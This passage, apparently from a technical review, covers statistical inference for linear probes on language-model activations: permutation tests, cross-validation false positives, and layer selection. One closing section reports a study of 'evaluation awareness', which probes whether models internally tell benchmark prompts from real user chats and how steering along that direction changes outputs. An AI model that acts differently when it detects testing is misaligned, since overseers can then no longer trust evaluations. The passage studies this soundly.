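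An average of 1 gives an unbiased estimate only if β is unrelated to the sample's principal components. Li and Sur assume that these components point in uniformly random directions, independently of β. If β lay entirely along one of the 300 observed components, the estimate would be 13.7 times too large.

In exchange, the method allows heavy tails and dependence between examples. Li and Sur tested it with 500 examples and 1,000 coordinates on five difficult designs, including a time series, heavy-tailed activations and data with 50 strong latent components. Their estimator's errors closely followed a normal distribution, while those of a degrees-of-freedom correction did not. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because the degrees-of-freedom correction used the identity matrix in place of the true Ω.

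Language-model activations violate, or nearly violate, two of the method's assumptions. The basic version fails when a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest, which massive activations can cause, or when the label depends strongly on particular principal components. Li and Sur's extended version uses principal components regression for the dominant components and applies the spectrum-based correction to the rest. Its test for alignment between β and the components would be worth running on a probe even without the correction. However, their main guarantee applies to the errors of all the coordinates taken together. To extend it to particular coordinates, they assume that the entries of β are exchangeable, meaning that no coordinate is special in advance, which is hard to reconcile with a claim about one specific coordinate.

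### Results for non-Gaussian activations

The proofs for the proportional regime rely heavily on the activations being Gaussian. In that case, the part of a coordinate that the others can't predict linearly is independent of them, whereas for other distributions it is only uncorrelated with them. Liu (2024), in *Stability of a Generalized Debiased Lasso with Applications to Resampling-Based Variable Selection*, describes the normality of the de-biased lasso for correlated, non-Gaussian features in this regime as an open problem. Li and Sur's result covers some non-Gaussian designs, but only those whose principal components point in random directions.

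Liu proves a weaker result for correlated features with light tails and well-behaved eigenvalues. If one column of X changes, a simple formula approximates the new de-biased estimate without another lasso fit. The conditional randomization test then takes much less computation. It replaces a coordinate with random draws from its distribution given the other coordinates, recomputes the statistic for each draw, and compares the results with the original. The test doesn't require a normal approximation for the statistic, but the researcher has to know the whole conditional distribution, which Σ determines only for Gaussian activations.

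The guarantee is also weak at practical sample sizes. Liu's bounds on the error and on the fraction of exceptional coordinates shrink like n^(−1/18), ignoring logarithmic factors, and n^(−1/18) is still 0.46 for a million examples.

Liu gives an example where the update formula is exact but the estimate is not normal. In it, the noise is non-Gaussian and a single example accounts for a substantial part of one column's total squared length. A coordinate with a massive activation on one input would produce such a column. The split-sample t test doesn't need Gaussian activations, but it would also be unreliable here, because one value of ψ could dominate the average.

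### Estimating the total predictable variance

A researcher may care less about one direction than about how much any linear probe could predict. The answer is βᵀΣβ, the variance of the best linear predictor, and estimating it takes far fewer labels than estimating β. For two different examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂),

E[y₁y₂x₁ᵀΩx₂] = E[xy]ᵀΩE[xy] = βᵀΣβ.

Averaging y₁y₂x₁ᵀΩx₂ over all pairs therefore gives an unbiased estimate, and 300 examples provide 44,850 pairs. Kong and Valiant (*Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, 2018) prove that, when the covariance is known, the predictable share of the label's variance can be estimated with an error of order √(d + n)/n. Their result allows a dense β and any relationship between label and activations, if certain fourth moments are bounded. For a fixed accuracy, the number of labels needed grows only as √d, whereas learning a good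 probe can take a number proportional to d. They also show that with far fewer than √d labels, no method can reliably distinguish a label that is pure noise from one that is almost perfectly predictable.

For the running example, √(d + n)/n is 0.22. Under the global null, the average over pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.30 as a share of the label's variance. A one-sided 5% test then reaches 80% power only if the activations predict about 78% of that variance. With 1,000 labels, the standard deviation is 0.09 and the required share falls to about 23%.

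Replacing Ω with an estimate M is safer in a test of the global null than in a test of one coefficient. Under the global null, E[xy] is zero, so the average has mean zero for any M that doesn't depend on the labelled data, even if the unlabelled inputs come from a different distribution than the labelled ones. A bad M can reduce the test's power, but doesn't bias the test towards rejection.

The size of the estimate is more sensitive to errors in the covariance. Kong and Valiant's general bound adds an error of order ε when the covariance estimate has a relative error of up to ε in any direction. For light-tailed activations, keeping the relative error within ε in every direction takes about d/ε² unlabelled inputs, or 410,000 for ε = 0.1 with the constant set to 1.

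They also give a method for when Σ is unknown and there is no unlabelled data. To reach an error of order ε, it needs a number of labels that grows like d^(1−√ε), or somewhat more slowly if no eigenvalue is close to zero. These exponents are optimal, but the method needs bounds on β and on the largest eigenvalue. Without them, a label could depend entirely on directions with almost no variance, and telling it apart from noise would take a number of labels proportional to d. Their separate method for estimating the error rate of the best linear classifier assumes Gaussian activations, a logistic model and equally common classes.

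Cai and Guo study the same quantity for sparse β. They start from bᵀΣ̂b, where b is a fitted probe and Σ̂ is the covariance of all the inputs, and then use the labelled residuals to correct for errors in b. The best possible error is of order

‖β‖/√n + ‖β‖²/√(N + n) + k log d / n.

Unlabelled inputs reduce only the middle term. With 300 labels, the last term is 0.028k however much unlabelled data there is, so it exceeds Kong and Valiant's 0.22 once β has about eight non-zero coefficients. These comparisons leave out constants, but the average over pairs is clearly the better choice for a dense β.

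Such an estimate can show whether a weak probe needs more labels. Suppose a probe trained on 1,000 examples explains 10% of the label's variance on new inputs, but the predictable share, estimated by the average over pairs, is 50%. If Σ is known, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.11, so the layer very probably contains linear information that the probe does not yet use.

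## Held-out and permutation tests of a whole probe

A researcher who only wants to know whether a layer carries linear information about a label can test the probe's predictions instead of any of its 4,096 weights. Such a test requires neither a sparse β nor an estimate of Σ.

### Scoring a fixed probe on fresh examples

Suppose a researcher splits the 300 labelled examples in half, fits a probe w to the first 150 by any method, and computes the score wᵀx for each of the other 150. The test uses only one score and one label per example, so an ordinary t test can compare the mean scores of the two classes. The calculation doesn't use d, so it is the same whether the activations have 40 coordinates or 4,096.

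Kim and Ramdas (2020) develop this into a general method in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics*. They use one half of the data to choose a direction and the other half to test along it. If the global null is true, the chosen direction is in effect random, and the two classes have the same mean score along it. The test statistic is then approximately normal. They prove that, for several testing problems, the approximation error shrinks like 1/√n, whatever d is.

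A researcher can also test the AUC. If the scores are independent of the labels and have no ties, the AUC has mean 0.5 and variance

(n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of test examples in the two classes. With 75 examples in each class, the standard deviation is 0.047, so an AUC above 0.578 is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The null hypothesis is that this particular probe's scores are unrelated to the label. A real difference in mean scores also refutes the global null, but a non-significant result may only mean that 150 examples were too few to find a useful probe.

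Hai and Li give a formula for the power of such a test. Suppose a share α of the n test sentences carries a marker of the label, such as a gendered word, and the two marked groups are s standard deviations apart along the best direction. When s is small, the best probe's AUC exceeds 0.5 by about αs/(2√π), and the standard deviation under the null is about 1/√(3n). The smallest detectable share is therefore

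α ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n),

where z₁ is 1.64 for a one-sided 5% test and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. With s = 1, detecting a marker in 10% of sentences takes about 2,600 test sentences.

This formula can underestimate the detectable share. However large s is, the AUC can't exceed 0.5 by more than about α, because the probe performs at chance on unmarked sentences. With 300 test sentences and s = 10, the formula gives a detectable share of 3%, while the exact expression for the AUC gives 9%. Hai and Li measured values of s between 8 and 40 in real models, so the difference matters in practice. The formula also assumes the best possible probe. In Hai and Li's simulations with trained probes, the share needed for 50% power was 2 to 2.5 times the predicted share.

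### Shuffling the labels and refitting

A permutation test doesn't have to set aside half of the labels. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the real labels, for example by cross-validating a probe, and records its score T. They then shuffle the labels among the examples, run the whole analysis again, and repeat this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least T)/(B + 1).

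If the activations have nothing to do with the labels and the examples are exchangeable, the real labelling is one more random labelling. T is then equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so p is 0.05 or lower in at most 5% of cases. This holds for any n, d and type of probe. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, it also holds for any B, but 100 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.0099.

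The score has to measure performance on examples the probe did not train on. A linear probe can fit 300 random labels perfectly in 4,096 dimensions, so training accuracy would be 100% in every shuffle and the p-value would always be 1.

The researcher also has to repeat every step that uses the labels, including the choice of penalty. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which decodes from a language model's states how evidence bears on causal questions, selected the penalty again in each of 1,000 shuffles in one of its tests. If the penalty is fixed, refitting a ridge regression takes very little computation. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses the fact that the cross-validated predictions are then a matrix times the labels, and that this matrix depends only on the activations and the folds. The matrix needs to be calculated only once, after which each shuffle takes a single matrix-vector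 product.

*Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) states the null hypothesis as independence between the features and labels, which is a stronger claim than β = 0. Suppose a score has the same mean in both classes, but its standard deviation is 3 among 60 "yes" examples and 1 among 240 "no" examples. A permutation test of the difference in means then rejects about 25% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Rejecting independence is correct here, but concluding that β ≠ 0 would be wrong. With equal class sizes, the excess rejections disappear in large samples.

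### Testing a direction on its own training data

A researcher who has fitted a probe may want to know whether its direction w really separates the classes. Projecting the 300 examples used to fit the probe onto w and running a t test is circular, because their labels have already determined w.

If we randomly split n = 300 examples into two classes of 150, and each example has d = 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, the difference between the class means is noise, but its length is about √(4d/n), or 7.4. Along that direction, the two classes appear to be 7.4 standard deviations apart, and the t statistic is about 64. Kim and Ramdas note that the amount of overfitting depends on d, so a correction that works for one d would not work for another.

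Hai and Li ran into this problem when estimating s in a simulation with d = 768, n = 300 and a true separation of zero. The simple estimate was 3.24, close to the 3.2 that √(4d/n) predicts. A real separation of 3.24 would allow an AUC of 0.99. They then used cross-fitting, which multiplies the difference between class means in one half of the data by the difference in the other half, with a covariance estimate in between. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the product averages zero when there is no separation. The cross-fitted estimate was 0.50. Its square, 0.25, is well within the chance variation of the squared estimate, which has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for independent coordinates.

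Fresh examples remove the circularity. Projecting them onto w gives one score per example, so this is the same as the held-out test. It tests whether the score along w is associated with the label, but doesn't test the coefficient null for w.

### Comparing the class means directly

For a yes/no label, a two-sample test of the class means can check the global null without training a classifier. The classical version, Hotelling's T² test, uses the inverse of the sample covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when d exceeds n. One alternative uses the squared distance between the two class means as the test statistic and gets the p-value by shuffling the labels.

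Testing a classifier's accuracy often has less power than testing whether the class means differ. Rosenblatt (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found this in simulations. The possible reasons he examines include that accuracy is a discrete measure and that accuracy tests use the data inefficiently. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) also found that accuracy tests had less power than Hotelling's test in a setting where Hotelling's test works.

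Splitting the data reduces the power of the test. With 300 balanced examples, 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates and class means two standard deviations apart, the best possible probe has an AUC of 0.92. The test based on the squared distance has about 94% power. If the researcher instead takes the difference of means from one half of the data and tests it on the other half, the power is about 75%. Kim and Ramdas find that their split-sample tests lose a factor of √2 in efficiency, and they don't know whether any test that works at every d can avoid this loss.

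In the same example, the difference-of-means probe fitted to 150 examples has an AUC of only about 0.60 on new data. A test can therefore detect information that the fitted probe captures very poorly.

In real activations, the squared distance may mainly reflect noise in the few directions with the most variance. Rescaling the activations with a covariance estimate from unlabelled inputs can restore power without invalidating the permutation test.

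### False positives under cross-validation

Many researchers use cross-validation so that every example is used for both training and testing. The formula for the variance of the AUC then no longer holds, because the score of each held-out example depends on the labels in the other folds, and those labels are also used in the test.

Hai and Li measured how much this matters by running their full procedure on random noise that had no relation to the labels. They fitted logistic probes with five-fold cross-validation, repeated this with five different random splits, and averaged the five AUCs. They then compared three ways of calculating the standard deviation for a one-sided test at the 5% level:

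- the textbook value divided by √5, as if the five splits were independent samples
- the textbook value itself
- the textbook value multiplied by 1.4, a factor they chose to cover the largest inflation they had measured in sound designs

The table shows false-positive rates for some of their settings. The marked share affects how many examples come in matched pairs that stay in the same fold.

| Coordinates (d) | Examples (n) | Marked share | Splits treated as independent | Textbook value | Calibrated value |
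|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100 | 100% | 31.6% | 11.0% | 4.1% |
| 64 | 300 | 30% | 27.0% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| 64 | 300 | 100% | 27.1% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| 768 | 300 | 30% | 22.3% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 768 | 300 | 100% | 27.8% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 64 | 1,000, with duplicates | 100% | 37.3% | 21.8% | 12.0% |

Across all settings without duplicates, the rates were 22–32%, 7–11% and 2–4%. For the last row, Hai and Li deliberately broke the design by drawing 1,000 examples from a pool of 680. Duplicates can then land in both the training and test folds, and even the calibrated test fails.

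Dividing the standard error by √5 causes the worst error. Five splits of the same 300 examples give nearly the same AUC, so averaging them removes little of the noise. If they gave exactly the same AUC, dividing by √5 would lower the threshold from 1.64 standard deviations to 0.74, and the test would reject 23% of true nulls. Cross-validation also makes the AUC vary 17–31% more than the textbook value, which accounts for most of the remaining excess false positives.

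The false-positive rates at d = 768 are about the same as at d = 64, so the problem is dependence between the scores, not the number of dimensions. Each row for d = 768 uses 400 simulated datasets, so its rate is accurate to a few percentage points at best. These datasets also have only 2.6 coordinates per example, compared with 13.7 in the running example.

These errors add up when a researcher tests many probes. A family of 24 uncalibrated tests on pure noise produced at least one false positive 83–95% of the time. Calibration and a Bonferroni correction together reduced this rate to 3% or less in the settings with 1,000 simulated datasets. In Hai and Li's results on real models, calibration removed 14 of 176 nominally significant points, all with marked shares of 10% or less.

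The factor of 1.4 applies to their procedure and may be wrong for another. A researcher can avoid such a factor by using a single held-out split, or by shuffling the labels and repeating the entire cross-validation.

### Comparing a probe with a baseline

Researchers sometimes want to show that activations contain information that a simpler set of features lacks. Braun studied this problem in tests for benchmark contamination, which check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's items. A probe is trained to distinguish suspect items from reference items that the model wasn't trained on. Since the two sets may also differ in wording, the natural approach is to subtract a control probe's accuracy from the activation probe's, where the control is trained only on surface features.

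Braun simulated this with 96-dimensional activations, 12 layers, 200 suspect items and 400 reference items. The items differed on the surface, but the simulated model had memorised nothing, so every rejection was a false positive. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test rejected when the test statistic was the largest excess over the control in any layer.

| Control features | Accuracy of control probe | False positives |
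|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

A probe trained on more control features has to estimate its direction in a larger space from the same number of items, so it becomes less accurate. The activations then seem to contain information that the control features lack. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this problem, because the control probe and the activation probe both fall to about 50% accuracy and the difference between them vanishes. Shuffling tests the null hypothesis that the two sets of items don't differ at all, but the relevant null hypothesis is that they differ only on the surface.

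Braun solves this by comparing layers with each other, using weights that add up to zero. The control accuracy is the same for every layer, so it cancels. The false-positive rate was at most 2.5% for all three control sets. But the comparison tests whether separability changes with depth, which can also happen without memorisation. When surface differences became 50% easier to read in later layers, the test rejected 72% of true nulls. Subtracting a baseline profile, estimated by comparing reference items with one another, reduced this to 5%.

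On real models, the estimated baseline had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times as large as that of the permutation null. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun included the baseline's uncertainty instead of treating the baseline as known. A permutation test accounts only for the steps it repeats. Bootstrapping has a similar weakness if the researcher resamples the test items without refitting the probe. In Braun's simulations, that method had false-positive rates of 3.0–8.7%, compared with 2.0–2.5% for permutation with refitting.

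### Repeated fits are not independent samples

Li and Kim compare their 100 grammaticality probes with the shuffled-label probes using Welch's t test, which allows unequal variances, and adjust the p-values for multiple tests. Welch's test treats the 100 accuracies as independent, but they come from random subsets of the same data. If each run trains on 1,600 of 2,000 sentences and tests on the other 400, two runs share on average 80% of their training sentences and 20% of their test sentences.

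Suppose there is no real effect and the accuracies of the real-label runs have a correlation of 0.2, while each shuffled run uses a new shuffle and is independent of the rest. A one-sided Welch test at the 5% level then rejects the null hypothesis about 31% of the time with 100 runs, and about 43% with 1,000. Adding runs makes the estimated average for this dataset more precise, but gives no information about other sentences.

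Li and Kim's additional requirement of a five-point difference in accuracy gives much better protection. They based it on a control condition in which the probe read the sentence just before the grammatical difference appeared. In that condition, the difference from the shuffled probes was between −2.62 and 1.65 points. For a test on 2,000 sentences, five points is more than four standard deviations of chance accuracy. But their smallest benchmark has only 190 sentences, and an uninformative probe could exceed a five-point margin on that benchmark about 8% of the time.

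Treating the average over all runs as one test statistic is safer. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) averages a probe's score over repeated 80/20 splits and compares it with 200 label shuffles. This comparison is exact only if each shuffled score is also averaged over the same number of splits. All five of the paper's representations reached 0.005, the smallest p-value possible with 200 shuffles. A result with that p-value can survive a Bonferroni correction for at most ten tests, so studies with more tests need more shuffles.

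### Templated and grouped examples

Permutation tests require exchangeable examples, which many probing datasets don't have. Suppose a researcher writes 30 templates, makes ten statements from each by filling in different words, and gives all ten the same label. If the probe's scores have a correlation of 0.5 within a template, a t test that treats the 300 statements as independent rejects a true null about 40% of the time. Shuffling the 300 labels individually has the same problem, because statements from the same template no longer share a label.

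The shuffles have to match how the researcher assigned the labels. In this example, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole templates and keep each template within one fold. If each template instead has one true and one false version, the researcher should shuffle the labels within each pair. *Same Evidence, Different Target* has four labels and several examples per scenario. It draws a random relabelling of the four categories for each scenario and applies it to all of that scenario's examples.

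The number of groups then limits how strong the test's evidence can be. With six templates, three for each label, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below 0.05. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffles labels by participant to test probes on a network trained on brain recordings. One probe distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with an AUC of 0.67, but the AUCs from shuffled labels had a standard deviation of 0.106, so the p-value was 0.099.

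Keeping groups together doesn't always change the result much. Hai and Li built their sentences by combining every marker with every context, and found that ignoring the groups in cross-validation raised the AUC by at most 0.011. They warn that the increase may not be this small for naturally occurring text.

### Choosing the best layer

Testing each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers at the 5% level would give an 81% chance of at least one false positive if the results were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real chance is lower, but reporting only the best layer still inflates the result.

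Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise correct medical answers. They kept the correct and incorrect versions of each fact together when splitting the data and calculating confidence intervals. But they chose the best layer on the same test set they used to report its AUC. When they trained on shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers but reached 0.622 at the best layer. For a layer chosen in advance, an AUC of 0.622 on 200 independent test statements would be three standard deviations above chance.

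A researcher can correct for choosing the best layer by repeating the search over layers in every shuffle. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) did this with 45 pairs of true and false statements and 29 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. When labels were swapped at random within pairs, the best layer's AUC averaged 0.588 across shuffles and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of them. With the real labels it was 0.938, so the search over layers can't explain the result. If the researcher instead chooses the layer using only the training data, the held-out test needs no correction.

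Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also report the best layer. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to a user or to an evaluator, and tested whether this direction separated real user chats from benchmark questions. The best layer of each of their six models had an AUC above 0.7. With 200 test prompts, that is almost five standard deviations above chance, which is too far to result only from searching a few dozen layers. However, user chats and benchmark questions differ in topic and style, so many directions would separate them to some extent, with AUCs either above or below 0.5. At several layers, the AUC was below 0.5. Comparing the probe with random directions is therefore more informative than comparing it with chance, and they report that their probe passed such a check.

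### What a rejection shows

A valid rejection shows that the activations and the label are related, but only in the population the examples came from. In Vicidomini's experiments, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, so it classified most of the negated statements the wrong way round.

The relation may also come from something other than the property the researcher had in mind. Braun cites earlier work on benchmarks whose suspect and reference texts come from different periods. A classifier could tell the two sets of texts apart using only the text. A probe on the model's activations would find the same difference, and its p-value would be correct.

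A small p-value also doesn't show that training produced the representation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can accurately read any sufficiently smooth function of the input from a large enough set of random nonlinear features. They tested this with a simulated network whose inputs depended on two hidden factors. When the network had random weights and about 100 output features, a linear probe recovered both factors almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network.

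The two factors still explained much more of the activations' variance in the trained networks than in the random ones. With 1,024 features, they explained about 20% with random weights, 78% after training, and 99% after training with a penalty on large weights. Probe accuracy doesn't measure this difference. The simulation is also much simpler than a language model, and a complicated label could require far more random features than a real layer has, so a researcher has to check whether a random network is enough for a particular label.

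*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this check into a test by using 100 copies of the network with random weights instead of shuffled labels. Sentiment probes trained on 1,000 film-review sentences beat chance by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT model. No layer did significantly better than the random copies, although the gap grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

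In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. Probes on the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Adding random layers on top of the embeddings lowered this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly but significantly. Most of the location information the probes used was therefore already in the embeddings.

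Even if training did produce the representation, the network may not use it. Heidari and colleagues had another language model rate how strongly each model's output indicated that the model was being evaluated. The rank correlation between these ratings and their probe's scores was below 0.19 in every layer of every model. Yet when they added the probe's direction to the activations of four models during generation, the outputs of some of these models mentioned evaluation more often, and the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This intervention is evidence about how changing the activations along that direction can affect the output, which a probe's p-value cannot provide.
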